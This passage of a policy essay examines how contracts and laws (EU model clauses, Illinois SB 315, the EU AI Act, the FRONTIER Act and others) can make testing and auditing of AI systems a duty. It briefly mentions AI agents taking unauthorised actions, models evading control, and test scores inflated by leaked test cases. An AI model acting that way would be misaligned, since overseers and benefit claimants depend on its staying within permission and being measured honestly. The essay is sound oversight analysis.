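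The remedies are much better developed. If the contractor breaks the clause, the department can set a cure period and require new tests and repairs at no extra cost. If the contractor still doesn't comply, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions or end the contract. If a contracting officer added a verification table, the contract would contain most of a funded duty to verify.

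The instructions exclude management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says applying the policy to research is complicated and promises more guidance. Some of its most technically advanced uses of AI may therefore have the least guidance on testing.

### The EU's model clauses and the price of an audit

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides terms that a public buyer can attach to a larger contract. The Commission describes them as a working document and not its official position. The clauses require the supplier to test the system first, before delivery, against measures and thresholds defined in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test it in the buyer's environment. The buyer owes nothing extra for this work unless the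 contract provides otherwise, so the supplier has to include the cost in its price.

The clauses also entitle the buyer to audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must answer questions, make staff available and open its premises. If the audit finds a breach of these duties, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

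The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. At the earlier figures of $40,000 for the auditor and $20,000 for the supplier's staff, a clean audit costs the buyer $60,000 and an audit that finds a failure costs $40,000. This divides the supplier's costs fairly, but the buyer still pays $40,000 to find out that the supplier broke its promise. A contract could also make the supplier pay the auditor when the breach is serious. It should define "serious", because otherwise a buyer could avoid the bill by finding one missing document.

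The largest gap is in the pass marks, because the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy an empty shell and argues that buyers with little expertise will accept whatever the supplier proposes. The Commission had a good reason to leave the levels blank, since no single figure could suit every AI system, but Sanchez-Graells is right that most buyers need a library of worked examples to fill them in. He also notes that the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, which therefore has to supply most of the tools compared above.

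The EU model clauses have a lighter version for AI that EU law doesn't class as high-risk. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* explains that only the high-risk version has detailed audit terms and requires the supplier to assess the system's conformity before delivery. A buyer who starts from the lighter version may not realise that those terms exist.

| | M-26-04 | Energy Department | EU high-risk clauses |
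|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | No | Yes, by an unnamed tester | Yes, by the supplier |
| Pass mark | None | Each request for bids should set one | The buyer fills in a blank annex |
| Repeat | No | Yearly check of the two principles | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| Who pays for tests | Not stated | Contractor for tests after a breach; otherwise unclear | Supplier for its own tests; buyer for the auditor |
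| If the supplier doesn't correct a breach | Termination | Withheld payment, suspension or termination | Default |

### Which changes should trigger a retest

The EU clauses define a substantial modification partly as a change that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Often only a retest can show whether a change does this. The definition also excludes changes the supplier planned for in its first assessment, so scheduled updates might never count. American defence contracts leave a similar question open. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Defense Contracting* asks whether a new model version after the award is a contract change or merely software maintenance.

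A list of observable events is easier to apply. TAIRC mentions several changes that could invalidate earlier tests: a new model version, revised instructions, an altered safety filter, a new source of data and a new subcontractor. The benefits agency should add new tools, wider permissions and a new group of users to the list. Each event should trigger only the tests whose results it could affect. A new benefit rule, for example, calls for R1 but has little to do with R5.

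Repeating R5 in full after each of four updates would add $240,000 a year, or 12% of the contract price. If the copy of the case system is still accurate, each repeat costs $36,000 instead of $60,000, and the total falls to $144,000. The agency can save more by choosing when to repeat the test. Suppose one of the four updates gives the agent a new tool, one replaces the model, and two revise the agent's instructions.

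| Rule for repeating R5 | Cost with a new copy each time | Cost with the existing copy |
|---|---|---|
| After every update | $240,000 | $144,000 |
| Never, because the agency freezes the version | $0 | $0 |
| Only after changes to tools or permissions | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| In full after changes to the model, tools or permissions; 200 runs after other updates | $192,000 | $96,000 |

If the version is frozen, the supplier may charge for maintaining it after it becomes outdated, and the developer may withdraw the model. The agent would also miss security repairs while attackers kept learning. A freeze makes sense for a few months, such as during the busiest season for claims, if the agency allows urgent repairs.

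Retesting only after changes to tools or permissions is cheap and covers updates that let the agent do something new. However, it misses model replacements, and a new model may misuse tools that the old one used properly. If the agency thinks a new model has a 5% chance of introducing a defect that would cause $2 million of harm, a full repeat with an 80% chance of finding it prevents $80,000 of expected harm, enough to justify spending $36,000 on it.

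For revised instructions, the chance might be 2%. A full repeat would then prevent only $32,000 of expected harm, less than it costs. A repeat of 200 runs would cost $12,000 and find the defect about 42% of the time, preventing about $17,000 of expected harm. On these guesses, the last rule in the table is the best of the four, provided the existing copy stays usable. If the agency has to build a new copy each time, the short repeats cost $36,000 each, more than the harm they prevent.

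### Notice of changes and the bill for retests

The Energy Department's clause requires written notice before material changes that are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, but it doesn't specify how many days' notice. The right number depends on how long the tests take. R5's price includes half an hour of reviewer time per run, or 300 hours for 600 runs. Two reviewers working 35 hours a week would need just over four weeks, so 30 days' notice would be barely enough. The agency could hire more reviewers or require longer notice.

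The notice should identify the old and new versions and list every change to the model, instructions, tools, filters and permissions. The supplier should put the new version in the test copy on the day it gives notice, and keep the old version running until the agency has the results. According to TAIRC, the White House memorandum M-25-22 encourages terms that let an agency return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly.

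A supplier can only report model changes that it knows about. Legal 500 points out that a company using another developer's model may depend on that developer for information about changes, and advises the company to write a duty to share this information into its own agreements. The benefits agency should ask to see that term before it signs. It could also ask the agent the same 50 questions every week, since a sudden change in the answers may reveal an unannounced update.

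Whoever chooses a change should normally pay for the retest. The supplier pays when it updates the agent, and the agency pays when it asks for a new tool. If the developer withdraws a model, the supplier should pay, because it chose the developer and can negotiate a longer notice period. The supplier should install urgent security repairs at once, but the agency should pay for the retest, and the agent should lose its power to change records if the retest isn't finished within a set time.

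### How the duty fails, and how to notice

The supplier may learn the test cases in advance. M-25-22, as TAIRC describes it, recommends that agencies evaluate AI with their own data, which the supplier hasn't seen. The Energy Department's clause is muddled on this point, because it describes the collections of bias tests as provided by the contractor but also as approved and defined by the government. If a test has leaked, the AI will tend to score higher on the old questions than on new ones. If the benefits agent gets 97% of R1's original 500 questions right but only 90% of 500 new ones of similar difficulty, the 7-point gap is probably not due to luck, which would typically produce a gap of about 1.5 points.

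Buyers can get into the habit of waiving tests. *Challenging Waiver of First Article Testing Requirements* (Rawat, 2026) describes a dispute over air duct hoses that the Defense Logistics Agency bought in 2025, without a first article test, from a bidder that had supplied the same hose before. A competitor objected that the earlier approval had used a less rigorous standard, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears such disputes, let the waiver stand and declined to judge the earlier approval. Relying on an earlier approval is sensible for an unchanged hose, but an AI agent's model, tools and instructions may all change while the product name stays the same.

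An agency can spot the habit by tracking its waivers. Warning signs include a rising share of waived tests, the same reason copied from form to form, and signatures dated after the system went live. Someone has to keep these records, however, and TAIRC cites GAO's finding that the four agencies in its review of AI purchases were not yet systematically collecting lessons learned. Each waiver should expire at the system's next update, so that an official has to decide again whether to waive the test.

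A late change to a pass mark can have a good explanation. The agency might discover that its own officers answer only 93% of R1's questions correctly, so requiring 95% from the agent may be unreasonable. But if R3 finds a gap of 2.6 percentage points and the agency then raises the permitted gap from 2 points to 3, it probably did so to excuse the result. An amendment dated after the first results is a sign of this. The contract should require the report to show the result against both the old and new marks, with the signature of the official who approved the change.

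Dependence on the supplier is the hardest failure to repair. Suppose the agency has closed its telephone service and would have to spend $1.5 million to restore it. If a defective agent is likely to cause $600,000 of harm, the agency will keep using it, and the supplier knows this. The strongest sign of dependence is that the supplier repeatedly fails tests without ever losing a payment. An earlier sign is that the agency has no dated and costed plan for working without the system. The agency should therefore keep the telephone service open until the agent passes R5, and make sure it can move its data to another supplier.

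### Do these terms drive suppliers away?

Some suppliers will charge more or refuse to bid on these terms. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports the concern that broad wording in the Defense Department's guidance could lead officials to apply it unevenly and could deter smaller companies new to government work. Mondaq adds that a contractor could face claims under the False Claims Act if it implies that it has validated a model in an environment where it hasn't, especially when payment depends on performance milestones. A company with 20 employees may not have the lawyers that a large company has to manage that risk.

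Government policy offers reasons both for and against such a duty. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing And Faster*, an April 2026 executive order established a preference for fixed-price contracts or, where appropriate, contracts that tie profit to performance. Payment for passing a test fits that order well. But in September the Defense Department told its buyers to reduce accounting and audit burdens that only the government imposes, to make it easier for commercial companies to compete.

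The objection is strongest against vague duties, because a supplier can't price an open-ended promise. It can price 600 runs with a published pass mark and a 30-day cure period. The benefits agency can also lower the cost for small suppliers by paying for the first round of tests and making its decisions on time. If the agency withholds $200,000 for three months from a company that borrows at 12% a year, the delay costs the company about $6,000. The agency could add that amount to the price and still keep the incentive.

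Some bidders will withdraw because they realise their agent would fail the tests, so a withdrawal doesn't always hurt the agency. Others will withdraw because they have better customers, and the agency can't easily tell the two groups apart. It can measure the effect on price by asking every bidder to price the testing terms separately. If the terms add $40,000 to the cheapest suitable offer, the agency can compare that with the harm they should prevent. If nobody bids, the agency should look for a vague or unlimited duty to remove before it considers removing a test.

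## Making testing and verification a legal duty

A contract protects only the buyer that negotiated it. A supplier that dislikes the benefits agency's terms can sell to an agency that asks for less, and a developer may have no contract with any of the people its model could harm. A statute can cover every developer above a certain size. But legislators can't write a verification table for systems that don't exist yet, so a law has to state more generally how much testing is enough.

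### Four ways to state how much is enough

A law can fix a share of spending, list the tests, require a result, or leave the matter to an examiner's judgement.

| Form of duty | Example | Main strength | Cheap way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | A third of AI research budgets | The money grows with development | Relabel existing work as safety |
| List of tests | New York City's bias audits | Easy to check | Prepare the system only for those tests |
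| Result to be shown | At most one unauthorised action in 10,000 cases | The supplier can find a cheaper method | Run an easy version of the test |
| Examiner's judgement | Supervision of large banks | The examiner can respond to new dangers | Win over the examiner |

Suppose a state required suppliers to spend 10% of each benefits agent's contract price on testing it. The supplier in the running example would have to spend $200,000, more than the $180,000 price of R1 to R5, but it could do this by running R1 (accurate advice) 20 times. A law that listed R1 to R5 as required tests would prevent this, though it would not cover any danger that appeared after legislators wrote it.

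Requiring a particular result also hides the cost of proving it. Showing that an agent takes at most one unauthorised action in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $1.8 million even with a single copy of the case system. An examiner could see that an agent with permission only to read records doesn't need that test. But two examiners might treat the same agent differently, and a supplier can't work out its testing costs until an examiner has decided.

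A law can combine these forms by listing a few required tests for every agent and letting an examiner add others up to a stated cost. This would give suppliers a predictable minimum while still allowing for the unexpected.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, is the best-known proposal for reserving a share of spending for these purposes, but it was not a draft law, and none of the laws described below requires such a share.

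Requiring companies to devote a third of their research spending to safety can fund research into tests that nobody knows how to run yet, which a list of required tests can't do. It also protects safety teams near a deadline, because the company can't cut their funding below that third. And it makes faster development more expensive, since every extra $2 of other research requires another $1 for safety.

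A spending requirement doesn't guarantee any particular test, however. A developer with a $3 billion research budget would have to spend $1 billion on safety. It could spend $990 million of that on making its models follow instructions better, which customers would pay for anyway, and $10 million on looking for dangerous behaviour. The developer's own accountants would be the first to decide whether teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is safety work or product development. The developer would still choose the researchers and could keep their findings private.

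Besides proposing that a share of spending go to safety, Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues argued in the same paper that regulators need access to advanced systems before release, to evaluate them for dangerous abilities. The spending share makes more sense as a rule for public funders, which can choose the projects themselves, than as evidence that a company has checked its model.

### Publishing a plan and proving that it worked

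The first US state laws on the largest developers require them to publish their approach to safety. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators dropped the independent audits in earlier drafts and lowered the fines, but kept a rule that developers report incidents within 72 hours.

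A published plan is useful because staff, journalists and rivals can compare it with what the developer does. But if a developer publishes a plan to test whether each model gives help with biological weapons, outsiders still need evidence that the developer ran the test, that the test was a good one and that the result met a sensible pass mark.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls two of these checks compliance assurance and adequacy assurance. The first checks whether a developer follows its framework, and the second whether the framework meets minimum government standards. ARI argues that the state laws don't guarantee such a minimum and that developers can revise their commitments at will.

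### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires a yearly independent audit, which California's and New York's laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, such a developer must hire a third party every year to do the audit. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in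 the other. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the work. In its report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and explain any material departure from the Act's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This is mainly a compliance check, and the developer writes much of what it has to comply with. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds and uses outside evaluators, but the Act doesn't specify any threshold, test or number of runs. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had fully complied with a weak plan. When a large developer releases a model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.

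The Act may even encourage vague frameworks, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own. A promise of 600 test runs before every release is riskier than a promise of appropriate testing. Developers must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so weakening a precise promise would at least attract attention, but this rule doesn't stop them from writing a vague framework in the first place.

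The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund for independent assessments would collect $10 million to $50 million from each company. If a thorough audit cost close to that, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the fine, though the risk of bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

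The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act would not cover an AI agent that wrongly turned away thousands of benefits claimants.

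### Europe requires the tests themselves

The European Union's AI Act makes testing itself a duty. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming. Developers must also reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

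Developers pay for these evaluations and usually run them themselves. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than the Illinois fine does.

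The AI Act doesn't specify which tests developers must run. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply, gives more detail. It describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Signatories should also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. Excusing a failed search is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but a regulator should check how much time and access the developer offered to those who declined.

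The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which can include assessing people's claims to public benefits. For most of these uses, the supplier checks its own system. A European benefits agency therefore can't assume that an outsider has tested the agent it is buying, even if outsiders have tested the model inside it.

### California's verifiers are optional

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension will include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. But the law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

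The second law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. An auditor can't seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit, and members of the public can report misconduct. These rules should make audits more trustworthy but don't create demand for them. The register will also open a year after the audit duty begins in Illinois.

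### Federal agencies must test high-impact AI

The White House memorandum M-25-21 places the duty on the buyer by requiring federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. Agencies had until April 2026 to put this and other precautions in place. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An AI agent that decided federal benefits claims would almost certainly count. An agency might argue that one giving only advice would not, although wrong advice can stop someone from applying.

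An agency's chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the White House budget office. A shortage of money isn't a valid reason by itself, but an official with no test budget could describe the resulting delay as an obstacle to operations. The memorandum doesn't fund the tests, and a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress.

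| | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who checks | Who pays | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Tests, including attacks | AI Office | Developer | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | A published plan that they follow | No required auditor | Developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | A published plan | No required auditor | Developer | January 2027 |
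| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | A plan and a yearly audit | Outside auditor | Developer | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state and designated verifiers | Criteria for verifiers; no compulsory audit | State agency | Developer, if it hires a verifier | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration and independence | State agency | Auditors pay registration fees | January 2029 |
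| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Tests before high-impact use | The agency itself | The agency | April 2026 |

None of these rules requires both a specific test and an outside check of its result. The EU's rules come closest for developers that sign the code.

### The promises of September 2026

Companies have promised some of what the laws leave out. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged separately to host outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators but kept considerable control over who takes part and whom the evaluators can interview. An evaluator can't enforce the original pledge if the company later narrows its access.

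From 2028, the Illinois law could make such a promise binding. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer can be fined for not following it. OpenAI will risk a penalty if it writes its evaluators' access into its framework and then withdraws that access without changing the framework, but the promise will remain voluntary if the framework leaves it out. Each company's framework will therefore be a good indication of how firmly it intends to keep its pledge.

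Voluntary arrangements can also help legislators write better rules, because legislators can learn from them how much time and access evaluators need instead of guessing. If an evaluator needs three weeks and access to training records to answer a question, the law can require that much.

### What an audit can establish

An audit can be compulsory and still prove very little if the auditor has to take the developer's word for most things. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor has taken on trust. A developer's claim that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before release shows how the levels differ:

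- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can speak mainly about one system. It might examine the model and the test report, but would have to assume that the report was complete.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information and considers risks across the company. It might discover from internal records that managers had shortened the test to keep a release date.
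- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted. It might check the computing logs itself to see which tests the developer ran.
- At level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception, such as a hidden set of worse results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all developers of leading models. They want the most advanced of these developers to aim for level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 still need research, so developers could not yet comply with a law that required them.

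The Illinois law doesn't specify a level. Its access rule is broad enough for level 2, but what counts as "reasonably necessary" depends on the auditor's plan, and an auditor competing on price may plan a shallow audit. Legislators could fix this by setting a minimum level and requiring the published report to state the level reached.

They could also specify when an audit finding expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want reviews after major releases and serious incidents as well as periodic audits. Under Illinois's yearly audits, a developer that releases a new model every four months could replace the audited model twice before the next audit.

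Many contributors to the proposal work for evaluators and testing companies that could gain business from it, which is a reason to be cautious about their call for rapid growth in auditing. This conflict of interest matters less for the proposed levels, which make it easier to recognise a weak audit.

### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It was still a bill when Sexton wrote about it in August. ARI's blueprint and Sexton's plan for Third Way are policy proposals. They differ mainly in who examines a model and who can stop its release.

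| | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Third Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Licensed private verifiers | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | The US testing institute or licensed verifiers |
| Decision on safety before every release | Not required | Release depends on conditions in an approved framework | Required |
| How officials can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order | Emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | A model that fails review can't be released |

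Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton's main criticism is that the Act doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. This omission matters most when a danger is serious but not obviously imminent, because a verifier might describe it in a report without triggering the emergency power.

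ARI would put government examiners in charge from the start because it sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. One team would test the models and another would inspect the developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Each team could catch problems the other missed. The testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and the inspectors might find that the developer had never run a test.

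Private verifiers could join later, in each area of risk once enough of them had qualified. ARI lists five such areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control. If the law covered six developers, the government would do 30 examinations in each round. In ARI's second phase, the government would still do all 30, and private verifiers chosen by the developers would do another 30. This would show whether verifiers reached the same conclusions as officials, but it wouldn't reduce the government's work. The government's workload would fall only in the third phase, when each developer would choose one verifier, the government would assign another, and officials would still do a share of the examinations.

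ARI's plan deals best with weak frameworks, because the government would set minimum standards and always judge for itself whether a framework meets them. Its definition of a covered developer, which combines 10²⁶ computing operations with at least $100 million spent on training in the past year, is also better than the one in Illinois. ARI's plan would cover a start-up that spent $300 million on training but had revenue of only $50 million. The same start-up could avoid the audit in Illinois, even though its model might be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

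However, the plan depends heavily on money and staff. Sexton puts the US testing institute's budget at $15 million a year and considers $100 million necessary. Without a budget increase of that size, compulsory review would probably lead to long queues or superficial tests.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation, according to ARI. Any developer's blueprint is worth checking for who decides whether a safety framework is adequate, because a law that only requires developers to comply with their own frameworks leaves that decision to them.

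Developers audited under a federal law might not need a second audit in Illinois. The state can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires equivalent incident reports and independent third-party audits. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might qualify. It is less clear whether ARI's government examiners would count as a third party.

### Cost to small firms

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software industry group, was concerned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill. By August 2025 BSA opposed the bill outright, according to its *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

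The concern is reasonable because much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $500,000 audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million but 10% at one that earns $5 million. Size thresholds deal with most of this problem. Illinois's audit duty doesn't apply to small developers, and a small supplier that builds on a large developer's model would not need its own audit.

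Small auditors may have more reason to worry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees that high would drive out some of the independent evaluators the law is meant to encourage, so California should base fees on auditors' revenue or pay part of the cost from taxes.

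### Delay

Sexton accepts that government reviews can be slow, citing the US Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to act. This objection applies much more to compulsory approval before release than to the Illinois law, which lets developers release a model without waiting for an audit.

Compulsory review before release makes sense only for models that could cause very large harm, as a rough calculation shows. If a new model would bring $5 million in benefits a day, a review lasting 20 business days (28 calendar days) would cost $140 million in lost benefits. To justify that cost, the review would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 14 percentage points, which is implausible for most models. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.14 percentage points would be enough.

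The delay can also do less harm than this. Examiners can start work during training, and Sexton wants the people who defend critical infrastructure to receive new models before the public does. A law should also specify what happens if the examiner misses a deadline. Automatic approval would reward a developer for answering questions slowly, while an unlimited wait would let an underfunded agency block releases without finding anything wrong. A short extension that ends in a written decision would avoid both problems.

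### Too few qualified auditors

A law can require more audits than qualified people can perform. Brundage and colleagues see expanding auditing quickly without lowering its quality as one of the main challenges, and suggest accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations. ARI would give verifiers none of the work until an official certifies that there are enough of them.

The shortage is a stronger argument against auditing every AI product than against auditing the largest developers. If eight companies met the Illinois thresholds, they would need only eight audits a year. But those audits would require people who understand both safety testing and how to examine a company. The Illinois law requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of such models, which should exclude firms with no relevant knowledge.

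Accounting firms could fill part of the gap, and California exempts licensed accountants from some of its register's rules if they meet certain conditions. Accountants know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, but they would need help to judge whether 600 runs or two weeks of attacks were enough. Relying on them alone would therefore favour checking compliance over checking whether the testing was adequate.

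### Leaks of secrets

Developers have good reason to protect what auditors see, because a leak could help attackers as well as rivals. Under the Illinois law, a developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can limit their copying and note-taking. The developer can also redact the published report if it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or using AI to summarise information that the developer can't share directly. They point out that companies already give confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. These precedents are evidence against the claim that secrecy makes audits impossible.

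Strict secrecy can still weaken an audit, because if auditors can't keep notes, nobody can later check how they reached their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors, which would need those records. The Illinois law makes the developer keep an unredacted copy of the report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but that copy may not contain the underlying evidence. A better arrangement would keep the auditor's notes in a secure room on the developer's premises, sealed so that only the auditor and the state can open them.

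The same law is unclear about whether officials can see the unredacted audit report. It gives the state agency and the attorney general access to the report subject to redactions, but elsewhere it refers to unredacted reports in their possession. The state should settle this before the first audits, because officials who see only the developer's redacted version can't tell whether it hides a failed test.

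### Certificates that reassure without good tests

A poor audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. An earlier draft of California's law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when someone was harmed. An injured person could have challenged that presumption, but the certificate would have made a lawsuit harder to win.

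The final law is much better on this point. A court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Developers still get some benefit from a good audit, but they have less reason to buy a bad one.

Buyers can make the same mistake outside court. An official at the benefits agency might learn that the developer had passed its audit in Illinois and decide to skip testing R5 (no unauthorised actions). That audit would have examined how the developer manages catastrophic risk, not what the agent does in the agency's case system. If all 20 agencies using the agent reasoned the same way, none would have tested it for unauthorised actions. Each certificate should therefore name the system and version examined, the assurance level, the date and the main risks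 left out.
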